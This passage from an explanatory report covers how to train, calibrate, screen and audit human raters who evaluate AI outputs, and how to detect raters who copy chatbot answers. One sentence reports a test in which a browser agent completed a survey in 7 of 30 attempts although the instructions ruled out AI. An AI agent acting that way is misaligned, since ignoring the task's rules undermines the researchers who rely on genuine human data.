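Only the practice texts on their own significantly improved accuracy overall, and the improvement was not significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately. Practice also changed what workers paid attention to. In samples of their explanations, the share of comments about content doubled from 25% to 50%, while comments about form, such as grammar and style, fell from 47% to 33%. Workers' confidence rose more than their accuracy, with the share of "definitely" answers increasing by about 14 points, from roughly 50% to 65%, and accuracy by 5 points.

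Telling human text from machine text is a different task from judging whether a dose is right, and three practice texts provide much less training than a calibration round. The experiment is still useful because each text had a known source, so the researchers could measure accuracy directly, while most evaluations of quality can only measure agreement between raters.

Psychologists have studied rater training for much longer, mainly for managers who assess employees. They prefer frame-of-reference training, which gives raters a standard for each quality they assess so that they share one idea of good and bad performance. According to *Beyond rating accuracy*, Bernardin and Buckley proposed it in 1981 as an alternative to rater error training, which had produced inconsistent results. In *Rater training revisited*, Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012) pooled over four times as many studies as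 a 1994 review and concluded that the method makes ratings more accurate.

A later experiment, *Rater training*, separated the parts of the method and compared them with a more rigorous control group than earlier studies had used. Explaining the standards raised agreement between raters but did not make them more accurate than the control group. Repeated practice ratings raised accuracy, and feedback on those ratings raised it further.

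For the health team, this suggests spending training time on scoring answers and reviewing the results rather than on a presentation of annotated examples. The evidence comes from a different kind of rating, but it fits Clark and colleagues' finding that workers did slightly better when they practised and got feedback than when they only read instructions.

### Measuring differences that remain after training

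Trained raters can still differ in how lenient they are. Researchers in machine translation measure this with a "calibration set" that works differently from calibration examples: every rater scores it, but nobody sees the agreed scores. (Terms vary. Küpers (2026), in *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark*, uses "calibration items" for known good and bad translations that help screen out unreliable raters, which others call gold items.)

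In *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs*, Licht, Gao and colleagues (2022) worked with professional translators who had been trained and given a rubric with examples for every point on the scale. The translators still applied the scale differently, so the researchers had all of them score the same 1,000 pairs of English sentences, chosen to span a wide range of quality. If the agreed average on this set was 3.0 and a rater averaged 3.2, the researchers could subtract 0.2 from that rater's other scores. In the main study, they applied this correction to each language pair as a whole, and the correlation between human scores and an automatic metric rose from 0.797 to 0.854. Because the metric is only a rough guide to quality, this increase suggests, but doesn't prove, that the corrected scores are better.

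The correction could reverse the health team's result. Suppose one group of raters scores version A and another scores version B, and the agreed average on a shared calibration set is 1.4 out of 2. A's raters average 1.5 on the shared set and B's raters average 1.3, so A's raters are more lenient. If A then gets 1.5 and B gets 1.4 in the main evaluation, A seems to be ahead, but after correction A has 1.4 and B has 1.5. Having every rater score the same number of outputs from each version is simpler, because a lenient rater then raises both averages.

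Subtracting each rater's average score only helps if raters differ by a constant amount. Knowles and Lo studied sets of about 100 translated segments, each scored from 0 to 100 by 8 to 17 raters. One rater never went below 52, and another gave every segment a score between 83 and 87. Some used the whole scale, while others kept close to its tick marks. For English to Japanese, the median rank correlation between two raters was only 0.25. If two raters rank the answers differently, shifting their averages won't make them agree, and the team has to revisit the instructions.

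### Drift over weeks

Raters' standards can also change during a long evaluation. A rater who has seen 50 answers omit the same warning may stop marking the omission down, and another may make up a rule for a case the rubric doesn't cover. If the health team has A's answers scored in the first week and B's in the fourth, and raters grow more lenient in between, the comparison will favor B. Mixing both versions into every session prevents most of this bias, but a team that compares scores over time, such as this month's version with last month's, needs to measure the drift.

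To check whether raters' standards have drifted, the team can hide some answers from the first week among the new ones in the fourth and compare each rater's two scores. Suppose a rater re-scores 40 old answers and gives 30 the same score, 9 a higher one and 1 a lower one. If the rater were inconsistent but had not drifted, scores would rise about as often as they fell, and a split at least as uneven as 9 to 1 would happen only about 2% of the time. This rater has probably become more lenient. If five scores had risen and five had fallen, the rater would be unreliable on those answers but would show no sign of drift.

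Raters may remember old answers, which would hide some of the drift. Calibration examples don't work for this test because raters have already learned the agreed scores.

The surrounding answers can also affect the result. Knowles and Lo looked at translated sentences that raters had scored twice. Raters scored the repeat an average of 1.9 points lower on a 100-point scale when it came after deliberately corrupted sentences in the same document, but the average hardly changed when it came before any corrupted sentence. The effect is small, but a team looking for small drifts should place old answers among new ones of similar quality. Knowles and Lo could not tell from their data whether raters also adjust their standards as the general quality changes.

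Some teams recalibrate on a schedule. For *Exposía* (2026), a study of student research proposals, nine instructors met every week during the semester to grade proposals together and discuss edge cases. If a weekly meeting changes the rubric, the team should re-rate a sample of earlier answers, or the new scores will not be comparable with the old ones. A senior instructor then recorded a calibration video for a later group, which gives every newcomer the same explanation but no chance to dispute it. Meta's translation project *SeamlessM4T* (2023) instead mixed calibration items into the evaluation and used them to correct scores for each language.

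### Agreement without validity

Calibration could teach raters to copy the people who wrote the examples. Suppose the health team's clinicians are cautious, and every answer they scored 2 ends by telling the person to see a doctor. Raters may learn that good answers end that way. If B's developers have trained it to add such a line, raters will then score B higher whether or not its advice is better. Raters will also agree more often, and the test set will not expose the problem, because the same clinicians scored it.

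Some evidence supports this worry. In *Rater training*, explaining the standards increased agreement without improving accuracy. Of the groups that Clark and colleagues trained, the one that judged stories after reading detailed instructions had the highest agreement (an alpha of 0.11, which is still very low), but its accuracy was exactly 50%. The many studies supporting frame-of-reference training do not fully answer the objection, because researchers usually measure accuracy against scores set by experts.

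The main reply is that under prescriptive instructions, raters are supposed to copy the team's standard. The team still needs to check that standard against an independent source, which it can do for medical facts. A clinician who did not work on the examples could score the test set, and the team could add answers that contain errors according to published guidance.

A test of trained raters should include a kind of error that their training examples never showed. If the examples showed wrong doses, for instance, the test could include a dangerous combination of medicines. A few untrained raters should judge the same answers. If the trained raters catch more wrong doses but fewer dangerous combinations than the untrained raters, the examples have narrowed what they look for. Clark and colleagues warned that pointing people to particular features could have this effect.

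The objection is much stronger for qualities such as clarity or warmth, where there is no guidance to check the clinicians' taste against. When a team uses descriptive instructions to collect raters' own opinions, it should withhold all scored examples. Raters can still practise with the form on answers that have no agreed score. The team should also be careful about dropping raters who disagree with the rest. Knowles and Lo point out that selecting translation raters for agreement could remove real differences between dialects. A health team could likewise lose the people who find an answer confusing because they read less well.

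The health team would do best to use separate raters for accuracy and satisfaction. If it has to use the same people, they should finish the satisfaction ratings before they see any accuracy examples.

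## Entry tests and hidden checks on rater quality

Calibration helps raters who read the answers and try to apply the rubric. Some raters don't read, and others try but cannot do the task. Teams look for both kinds before the work starts and while it is under way, roughly in this order:

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Platform filter | People in the wrong country; accounts with many rejected tasks | Workers with good records who are careless or unsuited to this task |
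| Qualification test | People who cannot apply the rubric | People who try hard only while someone is testing them |
| Paid trial | People who tire or quit | Steady workers who misjudge, unless someone checks their answers |
| Gold items | Errors on cases with an agreed answer | Kinds of error that the gold items don't cover |
| Attention checks | People who aren't reading | Attentive people with poor judgement |
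| Repeated items | People who contradict themselves | People who make the same mistake every time |
| Timing records | Ratings faster than anyone could read | People who leave the page open and do something else |

Researchers often publish little about these checks. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used an AI model to extract such details from 1,603 papers and found that researchers reported less about quality control when evaluating model outputs than when building datasets. Researchers reported screening crowd workers in 24.3% of all rating tasks from 2018 to 2021 and in 17.9% from 2022 to 2025. Crowdsourcing became less common over the same period, so the share of crowdsourced tasks with reported screening probably rose, from about half to about two-thirds.

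### Platform filters

Crowdsourcing platforms let a team choose who sees a task by country, language, number of past tasks and approval rate (the share of a worker's past tasks that clients accepted). *SRS-Stories* (2025), a study of AI-written stories for language learners, required Prolific workers to have an approval rate above 95% and more than 50 past tasks. *Beyond Labels* (2026), which timed people as they selected and ranked words, required at least 95% and 1,000 past tasks. These filters take almost no effort because nobody has to write or mark a test.

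Filters based on approval rate and number of approved tasks are also crude. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (Kummerfeld, 2021) compared workers on Mechanical Turk across 15 combinations of the two. Workers with approval rates below 99% did consistently poor work. The number of approved tasks predicted quality less consistently, and a minimum of 2,500 was enough. But in a follow-up restricted to workers with at least 99% approval and 1,000 approved tasks, only 60 of 92 scored 80 or above on the task. Such a filter can only be a first step, since about a third of the workers who passed it did unsatisfactory work.

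### How long a qualification test must be

In a qualification test, candidates rate a set of gold items and start work only if they match enough of the agreed answers. A short test leaves a lot to luck. Suppose the test has 10 items, the pass mark is 8, and a candidate is right with probability p on each item independently. The chance of passing is the chance of getting 8, 9 or 10 right:

45p⁸(1 − p)² + 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰

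For a candidate who is right 90% of the time, this is 0.194 + 0.387 + 0.349 = 0.93. The same method gives the other chances of passing:

| Candidate is right | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 16 of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% of the time | 93% | 74% | 96% |
| 75% of the time | 53% | 24% | 41% |
| 60% of the time | 17% | 5% | 5% |
| 50% of the time (guessing yes or no) | 5% | 1% | 0.6% |

Doubling the test from 10 to 20 questions while keeping the pass mark at 80% cuts the 60% candidate's chance of passing from 17% to 5% and slightly raises the 90% candidate's chance. Raising the pass mark to 9 out of 10 on the shorter test keeps out the 60% candidate equally well, but it also rejects a quarter of the 90% candidates. None of these tests reliably passes or fails someone who is right 75% of the time.

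The number of weak raters who pass also depends on who applies. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants are right 90% of the time and the other 80 are right 60% of the time. About 19 good and 13 weak applicants would pass the 10-item test. With 20 items, about 19 good and 4 weak applicants would pass.

*SafeTutors* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI tutors, gave candidates a 10-item test in which they confirmed or rejected the risk category assigned to a conversation. The pass mark was 8, and 24 of the 33 recruits from Prolific passed. If each recruit was either 90% or 60% accurate, this pass rate would suggest that about 24 were 90% accurate, and that one or two of those who passed were only 60% accurate.

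Requiring a perfect score is usually a mistake. *CounterCount* (2026), in which people counted features in images, set its threshold at 7 right out of 8 (87.5%) because, according to the paper, a perfect threshold would have rejected about a fifth of otherwise excellent raters for a single slip. That is the expected rejection rate for raters who are right about 97% of the time. For raters who are right 90% of the time, it would be 57%.

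These calculations assume that the test items are as hard as the real ones. The items also need a mix of correct answers. If every gold item in the health team's test contained a dangerous dose, a candidate who scored everything 0 would pass. One of the *SafeTutors* tests had five sound questions and five faulty ones, so a candidate who gave the same verdict every time would get only half right.

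A test can also check knowledge instead of rating skill. In *A Good Talk Does not Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!* (2026), raters had to answer 7 of 10 background questions about a research paper correctly before judging a video that explained it. The researchers told them not to use search engines or language models, which is hard to enforce online. A rater who passes such a test can follow the subject but may still apply the rubric badly.

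Testing can use much of a small rating budget. If 30 people apply to the health team and each rates 20 gold items, that takes 600 of the team's 1,000 ratings. The team could instead use 10 gold items at entry and hide another 10 in the paid work. A rater who is right 60% of the time would get at least 8 of the 10 items right on both sets only 3% of the time, while a rater who is right 90% of the time would do so 86% of the time. The entry test would still take 300 ratings, which is easier to justify if the team will use the same raters again.

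### *A Needle in a Haystack*: from 200 workers to 12

In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) combined a platform filter, a qualification test and a paid trial to find people who could judge summaries of news articles. They admitted only Mechanical Turk workers in the United States with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%, and tested 200 of them in four rounds of 50.

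The workers first read definitions and examples of six qualities, such as grammar and faithfulness to the article, and restated the instructions in their own words. They then judged three summaries, answering yes or no for each quality, and the researchers compared these 18 answers with their own. The last summary came with an attention check, a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers.

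Despite their near-perfect records, 62 of the 200 failed the attention check. Another 112 passed it but made more than one mistake in their judgements. Of the remaining 26, 8 made no mistakes and 18 made one. This pass mark probably excluded some good workers, because if errors are independent, someone who is right 90% of the time has only a 45% chance of getting at least 17 of 18 answers right.

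In the trial, which took about an hour, workers scored 40 summaries from 1 to 10 on how well each captured the important information. Of the 26 workers, 19 accepted the trial and 12 finished it. The researchers admitted everyone who finished, so the trial tested stamina but not whether the scores were right.

Finding these 12 workers cost $514, or about $43 each. The cost was low partly because the researchers paid the equivalent of $2 an hour for the qualification test and $7.50 an hour for the trial. At $15 an hour, with the platform's fees rising in proportion, each worker would have cost about $214.

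The 12 selected workers agreed with each other more than three researchers did on the same trial (an alpha of 0.40 against 0.20). The 12 workers were then invited to a new task, comparing the information in pairs of summaries, and the eight who completed it reached an alpha of 0.53. Alpha was 0.08 for 276 workers who had met the platform filters but skipped the tests. The tests may not explain all of this difference, because the selected workers also had much more practice, with 30 sets of summaries each compared with about two for the others.

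On 50 questions from the new task, the selected workers' scores had a correlation of only 0.03 with expert judgements. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65, so the true correlation could be anywhere from strongly negative to strongly positive. GPT-4, a 2023 model, had a correlation of 0.83 with the same experts, which makes it less likely that the questions were impossible to judge consistently.

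Zhang and colleagues conclude that their procedure finds workers who agree with each other but does not guarantee correct ratings, and they suggest adding a correctness check to the trial. If the health team's trial only requires raters to finish 40 answers, the team could end up with diligent raters who all miss the same drug interaction. Some of the trial answers should be gold items, and a clinician should read a sample of the rest.

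### Gold items and attention checks during the work

People who pass an entry test may put in less effort afterwards. *The challenge of variable effort crowdsourcing and how visible gold can help* compared testing at the start, testing at regular intervals, and doing both, on tasks such as marking objects in images. Doing both maintained quality significantly better than either alone, and warnings and bonuses tied to the results helped further. The gold was "visible", meaning workers learned how they had done on it. Hidden gold items give the team the same measurement without giving raters feedback.

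For *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), 14 people labelled the sentiment of comments on a political uprising in Bangladesh. Each had to reach a kappa of 0.65 before starting, and 2% of their later items were gold. Whenever a rater's agreement fell below the threshold, the researchers paused the rater, gave more training on the cases that had caused trouble, and retested the rater. They also reviewed the affected batches and had people relabel them where necessary.

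A 2% rate suits long projects, but the health team would learn almost nothing from it. A rater who does 100 ratings would see two gold items, and someone who is right 60% of the time would get both right 36% of the time. Giving ten gold items to each of ten raters would use 100 of the team's ratings and provide a rough measure of each rater's accuracy.

Even then, the team should not dismiss people automatically. A rater who is right 90% of the time has a 7% chance of scoring below 8 out of 10. With ten such raters, there is a 52% chance that at least one will. A low score is a good reason to pause the rater and read that person's ratings. The team should also set its rules for removing raters before it sees which version is ahead, because otherwise it could unintentionally choose a rule that helps B.

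Attention checks are easier to write than gold items because they need no expert answer. They range from a planted instruction to a deliberately ruined response. *SRS-Stories* gave each rater 11 stories, one of which had its paragraphs out of order, obvious grammatical errors and none of the vocabulary it was meant to teach. The researchers rejected raters who scored those aspects above 3 on the five-point scale. This kind of check works even when raters are free to disagree about which stories are good, because they only need to notice obvious flaws.

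The share of people who fail depends heavily on the platform and the check. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), only 4 of 424 people failed, compared with 31% in the Mechanical Turk study. Those 424 people needed an approval rate of only 80%, but Prolific had already selected them for experience in evaluating AI models, and they earned £15 an hour. The checks also differed, so the comparison cannot show which factor mattered most.

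Even a few attention checks can exclude careful people. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), which had people label German TikTok comments about immigrants, dropped a candidate who passed two of three checks because the pass mark was 80%. With three checks, that mark allows no mistakes, so someone who passes each check 95% of the time would be excluded 14% of the time. *Beyond Labels* also excluded anyone who missed even one of five gold questions, placed at the beginning, middle and end of the task. That rule is safe only if the questions are so easy that attentive people almost never miss them.

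Passing an attention check shows only that someone is reading. Another candidate in the TikTok study passed the checks but hardly agreed with the others on whether comments portrayed immigrants negatively, with an average kappa of 0.13. The researchers excluded this person as well. The candidate may have misunderstood the question or defined "negative" differently, and the attention checks could not show which.

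### Repeated items and timing

Repeated items don't require an agreed correct answer. Within a single session, they mainly show whether a rater is answering at random, and over weeks they can also reveal drift.

*XPASS-Vis* (2026), which collected people's ratings of how attractive images and videos were, combined repeats with two other signals. The researchers removed a rater for any of these reasons:

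- The rater's two scores for the same items differed much more than most people's did (over 2.5 standard deviations above the average difference).
- The rater gave one score far more often than most people did, by the same standard.
- More than 20% of the ratings took under 10 seconds for an image or under 30 seconds for a video.

The researchers removed 16 of 145 raters. The second rule is necessary because a rater who always answers 3 is perfectly consistent. The researchers chose the time limits by doing the task themselves, and the health team could easily do the same.

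Zhang and colleagues used task times to help explain why one of their 12 workers agreed so little with the rest. This person had passed the qualification test but submitted most of the trial tasks in less time than it takes to read the article at 130 words a minute. Without this worker, alpha rose from 0.40 to 0.45. Among the 276 unselected workers, however, keeping only the 25 who had spent long enough and finished at least three tasks hardly improved agreement.

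If raters know about a minimum time, they can wait it out. Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, surveyed Mechanical Turk workers and kept 148 usable responses. When a task had a minimum time, 41.5% said they spent the extra time on other things. They recommend against rejecting work because of its timing unless no human could work that fast. Timing records are most useful for deciding whose ratings to read first.

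### How model developers have screened raters

OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of its screening for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. It hired about 40 contractors through the freelance platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and chose them in four ways:

- Candidates flagged sensitive text, such as toxic or sexual passages, and the researchers measured how often the flags matched their own. The pass mark was 75%.
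- Candidates ranked several model responses to the same prompt, again with a pass mark of 75% agreement with the researchers.
- Candidates wrote responses to sensitive prompts. The researchers scored these from 1 to 7 and looked for an average of 6.
- Candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

The pass marks were flexible, and the researchers used their judgement to make the final selection. They also hired a second group from the same companies without giving it the screening test. The screened raters agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time, and the unscreened raters 77.3 ± 1.3%. Both groups strongly preferred InstructGPT's responses to the older GPT-3's.

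Screening therefore did not produce higher agreement, and it made little difference to which model won. It could still be useful, because OpenAI mainly wanted people who would notice harmful content, and agreement on overall rankings is a poor measure of that.

Later disclosures are patchier. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers describe their training data, Meta reported testing Llama 2's raters on reading, writing, sensitive topics and grading responses. Meta did not say whether these tests applied to the people who compared responses, and its later papers gave no comparable account. *PLLuM* (2025), a project to build Polish language models, had candidates score responses, rewrite bad ones and correct errors. It then gave them 100 gold items and kept only the candidates who agreed with experts often enough. If a candidate is right 80% of the time, their score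 on a 100-item test has a standard error of 4 percentage points, compared with about 13 on a 10-item test.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset of preferences among model responses from about 3,600 people in five countries. Everyone began with ten training tasks, and 9.4% of the training tasks were attention tests, in which only one response was relevant to the prompt. For instance, a request for a school science essay might get one essay, a recipe, a joke and advice on booking a cruise. Raters who failed two of these tests were excluded. The researchers also assessed raters in groups of 500, each from one country and language, and no group could start the main tasks until it had passed 85% of its attention tests.

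Raters had to explain their choices in writing, and auditors graded a sample of the explanations as low, medium or high quality. In training, 85% of a group's explanations had to be medium or high. During the main work, raters explained 28% of their choices, and the researchers removed people who repeatedly gave poor explanations, pasted in the same text or seemed to be using AI. They removed over 350 people in all.

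### Objections to testing raters

Gold items need an agreed answer, and many judgements don't have one. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that people comparing two responses may legitimately prefer different ones, so there is usually no true label to test them against. Teams can still use repeated items, written explanations and comparisons with one absurd response, and statistical models can estimate raters' accuracy without gold items. But these checks mostly identify people who are not trying. They cannot show whether someone has good taste, though the team does not need to know that for a descriptive question such as "Would you have been satisfied with this answer?"

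Workers can also learn which items are gold. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, by Checco, Bates and Demartini, shows that colluding workers can do this by exploiting the small size of a gold set. The health team can reduce the risk by making many variants through small edits, such as changing the medicine or the daily limit in an otherwise normal answer, and having a clinician confirm the score. It should also retire gold items after a while.

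Workers have good reasons to dislike some of these filters. Someone with 50 completed tasks and one unfair rejection has an approval rate of 98% and is excluded from every task that requires 99%. Someone with 2,500 completed tasks would need 26 rejections to fall below 99%, so the filter penalises new workers for bad luck. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, the median worker considered 98% a reasonable requirement, and 22.4% said a client had unfairly rejected their work for being too fast. Over half objected to tasks that require Mechanical Turk's "Masters" status, which workers said the platform had stopped awarding in 2019.

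Kummerfeld's results suggest that lowering the requirement from 99% to 98% would reduce the average quality of work. Huang and colleagues nevertheless recommend 98%, along with paid qualification tests and an explanation for every rejection. This seems a sensible trade-off for a team that runs its own test, because it can use the test to identify the weak workers the looser filter lets in. The team should also pay people who fail the test, and it can stop giving them work without rejecting their completed work.

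Screening raters by agreement or dropping dissenters after calibration can also remove people with honest minority views. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found that some projects treat disagreement as a sign of poor quality, which makes sense only when the instructions are prescriptive.

The best protection is to test people only on clear cases. They can fairly be tested on whether an answer that recommends 6 g of paracetamol a day is accurate, but not on whether a blunt answer is "helpful". *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), which collected opinions on harmful AI-generated images from people of different ages, genders and ethnic groups, used five obviously harmless images as attention checks. Software flagged people who failed these checks, worked very fast, contradicted themselves or wrote few comments. It also flagged people who nearly always chose "not harmful",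 since they would pass the attention checks without looking. Researchers then read each flagged person's ratings before deciding. They could count it in a person's favour if they had marked a harmless image "unsure" or given a sensible reason for an odd answer.

Manual review takes time, and reviewers have their own opinions. Even a check that seems neutral can change who does the rating. Raters for the five-country dataset had to explain their ratings in English so that auditors could read them, and the researchers say this may have made it harder to recruit less educated people outside English-speaking countries. The health team should therefore calculate its result with and without the raters it removed. If B wins only without them, the team should read the reasons they gave for their ratings before trusting the result.

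## Raters who use AI to do the rating

A rater can copy a question and both answers into a chatbot and submit its choice. Entry tests and hidden checks will often miss this, because chatbots pass ordinary attention checks and would recognise many of the errors in gold items.

When a rater uses AI to do the rating, the team doesn't get the human judgement it paid for. The model may be more accurate on some points, since a chatbot can probably answer questions about drug interactions better than most crowd workers can. But the team hired people to learn how people respond, and it could have queried the chatbot directly for much less money.

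Suppose the health team's raters, judging for themselves, would pick B in 50% of comparisons, while a popular chatbot picks B in 80% because its choices lean towards longer answers. If raters copy a share s of their ratings from the chatbot, B's win rate in per cent is:

50 × (1 − s) + 80 × s = 50 + 30s

If 1% of ratings are copied, B wins 50.3% of the time, which the team could not distinguish from a tie because the standard error for 1,000 ratings is about 1.6 points. If 10% are copied, B wins 53%, and if 35% are copied, B wins 60.5%, which would look like a clear victory.

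Copying also raises agreement between raters, since those who consult the same chatbot tend to give the same verdict. It also makes the ratings a weaker check on an AI judge, because the team is then partly comparing one model with another. If the judge matches people's own choices 70% of the time and the chatbot's 95% of the time, then with 35% copying it will match the "human" ratings 0.65 × 70 + 0.35 × 95 = 79% of the time, and more copying would raise that figure further.

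### What donated chat histories show

Most estimates of AI use depend on what workers admit or on software that tries to detect it from their writing. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, used more direct evidence, the chat histories donated by 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly. They matched these histories with records of 712,930 submissions the workers made to more than 127,000 studies between December 2022 and February 2026. When a worker had messaged ChatGPT during a study, they used an AI classifier to judge from the exchange whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of an answer.

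Workers had used ChatGPT this way in 7,100 submissions, or 1.0% (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 1.3%), with no detectable rise over the three years. Yet 68% of the workers had done so at least once. Both figures can be true because these workers had made about 1,750 submissions each, on average, so even rare use would put someone among the 68%.

The 5% of workers who used ChatGPT most, 21 people, accounted for 64% of assisted submissions. Leaving them out would cut the overall rate to 0.40%, which implies that even they used ChatGPT in only about 5.5% of their own submissions. Workers also tended to ask about particular questions rather than hand over a whole study, and 40% of assisted submissions involved only one exchange with ChatGPT.

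Clients approved and paid for 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions, against 99.7% of the rest. They approved or rejected 60 assisted submissions in which the chat showed that the study banned AI, and they paid for all 60. Of the assisted submissions, 53% involved choices, ratings or exact answers. Prolific's optional AI detector screens only open-ended answers, so it would not check the health team's comparisons and rubric scores.

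The 1% could be too low, because Sehgal and colleagues saw only ChatGPT histories, and 76.5% of the workers also used another chatbot more than once a month. It could be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT weekly, compared with about 63% of workers in a broader survey. The researchers also could not see whether workers submitted what ChatGPT had told them. Classifier errors matter less, because workers sent ChatGPT a message of any kind during only 1.76% of submissions, so the histories cannot support a higher figure. But the data come from one relatively good platform and stop in February 2026, and AI tools that can fill in web pages have improved since.

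Asking workers is less reliable. When asked directly, 11.3% of 504 Prolific workers said they had ever used AI to help with a study. Another group reported only how many statements on a list were true, and the counts implied 14.2%. If 63% of workers use ChatGPT weekly and 68% of those have used it on a study, the true figure should be at least 43%. Some workers probably forgot or kept quiet, though the donors were also unusually experienced.

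### Why estimates from single tasks are higher

In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 161 people summarise scientific abstracts, a task they chose because it is laborious for people and easy for chatbots. They then used a classifier trained on human and AI summaries to estimate how many of the participants' summaries were AI-written. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin ran a survey about drones and recorded copying and pasting. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (2026), Asher, Gold and colleagues looked for participants who pasted text or pressed too few keys to have typed their answers.

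| Study | Task | Platform | Estimated AI use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Over 127,000 studies of all kinds | Prolific | 1.0% |
| Xu and Malkin | Five-minute survey | Prolific | 8% |
| Asher and colleagues | Three studies, despite deterrents | Prolific | About 9% |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Summarising an abstract | Prolific | 33–35% |
| Xu and Malkin | The same five-minute survey | Mechanical Turk | 83.7% |

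Westwood and Frederick (2026) used a rate of 4.4% and projected that it would inflate a survey result by 2.3 percentage points. By the formula above, assisted answers would have to differ from the others by about 52 points to have that effect. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that Westwood and Frederick gave no sign of applying routine quality controls first and did not publish their questionnaire, sampling or analysis. One of these critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it, although both also helped produce the 33–35% estimate.

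The high and low figures can both be right. If workers used AI in 35% of submissions to the 2% of studies where it was most tempting, and in 0.3% of submissions to the rest, the overall rate would be 0.02 × 35 + 0.98 × 0.3 = 1.0%. Differences in method may also explain some of the gap, since a worker who drafts an answer in another program and pastes it in can look like a chatbot user. The 8% figure is also imprecise because it represents only four people out of 50.

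The health team should plan for more than 1%. Sehgal and colleagues found AI help more often in longer and better-paid submissions, and a tired rater might use a chatbot to compare two long medical answers. A small panel adds to the risk. If one of ten raters copies every rating from a chatbot, 10% of the ratings come from a chatbot, even if such raters are rare on the platform.

Programs that complete a study without a person seem to be even rarer on most platforms. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that found likely AI text in under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but flagged around 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth. Prolific funded the study and built the detector it used.

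### The contractors dismissed in 2026

Contractors who rate for AI companies also use AI to do the work. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, an investigation for the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) spoke to three people working on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand contractors. Two said that people had been fired for using AI. One contractor admitted using it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which had hired two of the three, said that its contracts ban using language models to complete projects and that it removes anyone it confirms has broken this rule.

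These projects also employ reviewers to check other contractors' work. An internal document tells the reviewers not to use AI detectors, which it calls unreliable, and to judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue, such as repeated words, AI-style punctuation or very fast work. It also tells them not to explain their suspicions, so that contractors don't learn what to hide.

These accounts are anonymous, so they don't show how common AI use is or how often reviewers accuse an innocent person. Speed is a poor clue to AI use. In Xu and Malkin's experiment, suspected AI users took longer than other people (a median of 607 seconds against 372, though the difference was not statistically significant), but in the experiment on summaries, people who admitted using AI took 22% less time.

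Removing everyone who uses AI will still leave other unreliable raters. A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox they had chosen responses at random or deliberately picked the worst.

### Rules and limits on copying

The easiest safeguard is to tell raters not to use AI. Veselovsky and colleagues divided 720 workers among nine versions of the summary task. In one version, they directly asked workers not to use AI and showed the abstract as an image so that its text could not be copied. Estimated AI use was 15.9% in that version, compared with 27.6% with no restrictions. Simply asking workers to use their own words made almost no difference. Images are probably a weaker obstacle now that chatbots can read screenshots.

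When Xu and Malkin asked Prolific workers to promise not to use AI, suspected use fell from 8% to zero, but with 50 people in each group, the drop could be due to chance. The request also worked on some browser agents, which are programs that operate web pages for their users. In February 2026 tests where the instructions ruled out AI, Claude's agent refused the survey in all 30 attempts, while Perplexity's completed it in 7 of 30.

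Asking raters afterwards whether they used AI catches fewer people than strict tests do. Veselovsky and colleagues caught 31 workers with such tests, which included checking for leftover text from ChatGPT's web page, and 11 of them admitted it. Asking is easy, though, and promising raters that their answer won't affect their pay should make it easier for them to be honest.

Blocking copy and paste can backfire. On Mechanical Turk, it reduced suspected AI use from 83.7% to an estimated 27.5% or more, but 29.4% of responses were then useless, such as "yes" to an open-ended question. Another 13.7% arrived without keystroke data, which suggests that some workers had disabled the page's scripts. Blocking also removes the best evidence of AI use. Xu and Malkin recommend allowing copy and paste and recording it.

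### Keystroke records and text detectors

Xu and Malkin flagged participants who copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, who pasted at least once for every open-ended question, or who said they had used AI. Two readers judged the written answers separately, and 80% of the participants they suspected had also triggered one of these rules. The researchers had no independent record of who used AI, so they could not measure either method's error rate.

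The health team cannot rely on pasted text to detect AI use, because a rater who only clicks "B is better" has nothing to paste. It can record whether raters copy the answers out of the page or switch to other tabs, but people switch tabs for many reasons. Counting frequent switchers as AI users was right for 79.9% of the 199 participants, but a rule that never flagged anyone would have been right for 77%, since only 46 participants were suspected of using AI.

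The team could ask raters to type a reason for some ratings and record the keystrokes. A rater might still copy an AI's verdict and invent the reason, but the effort removes much of the point of copying. The team should tell raters what it records.

Software that detects AI writing is a poor basis for accusing a rater of using AI. In *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025) asked several models to identify AI-written answers in four surveys from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so every answer the models flagged was presumably a false alarm. GPT-3.5 flagged 6% of answers on average, and GPT-4 flagged 42%. If one rater in 100 uses AI and a detector catches that person but also flags 6% of the others, about six of the seven people it flags did not use AI.

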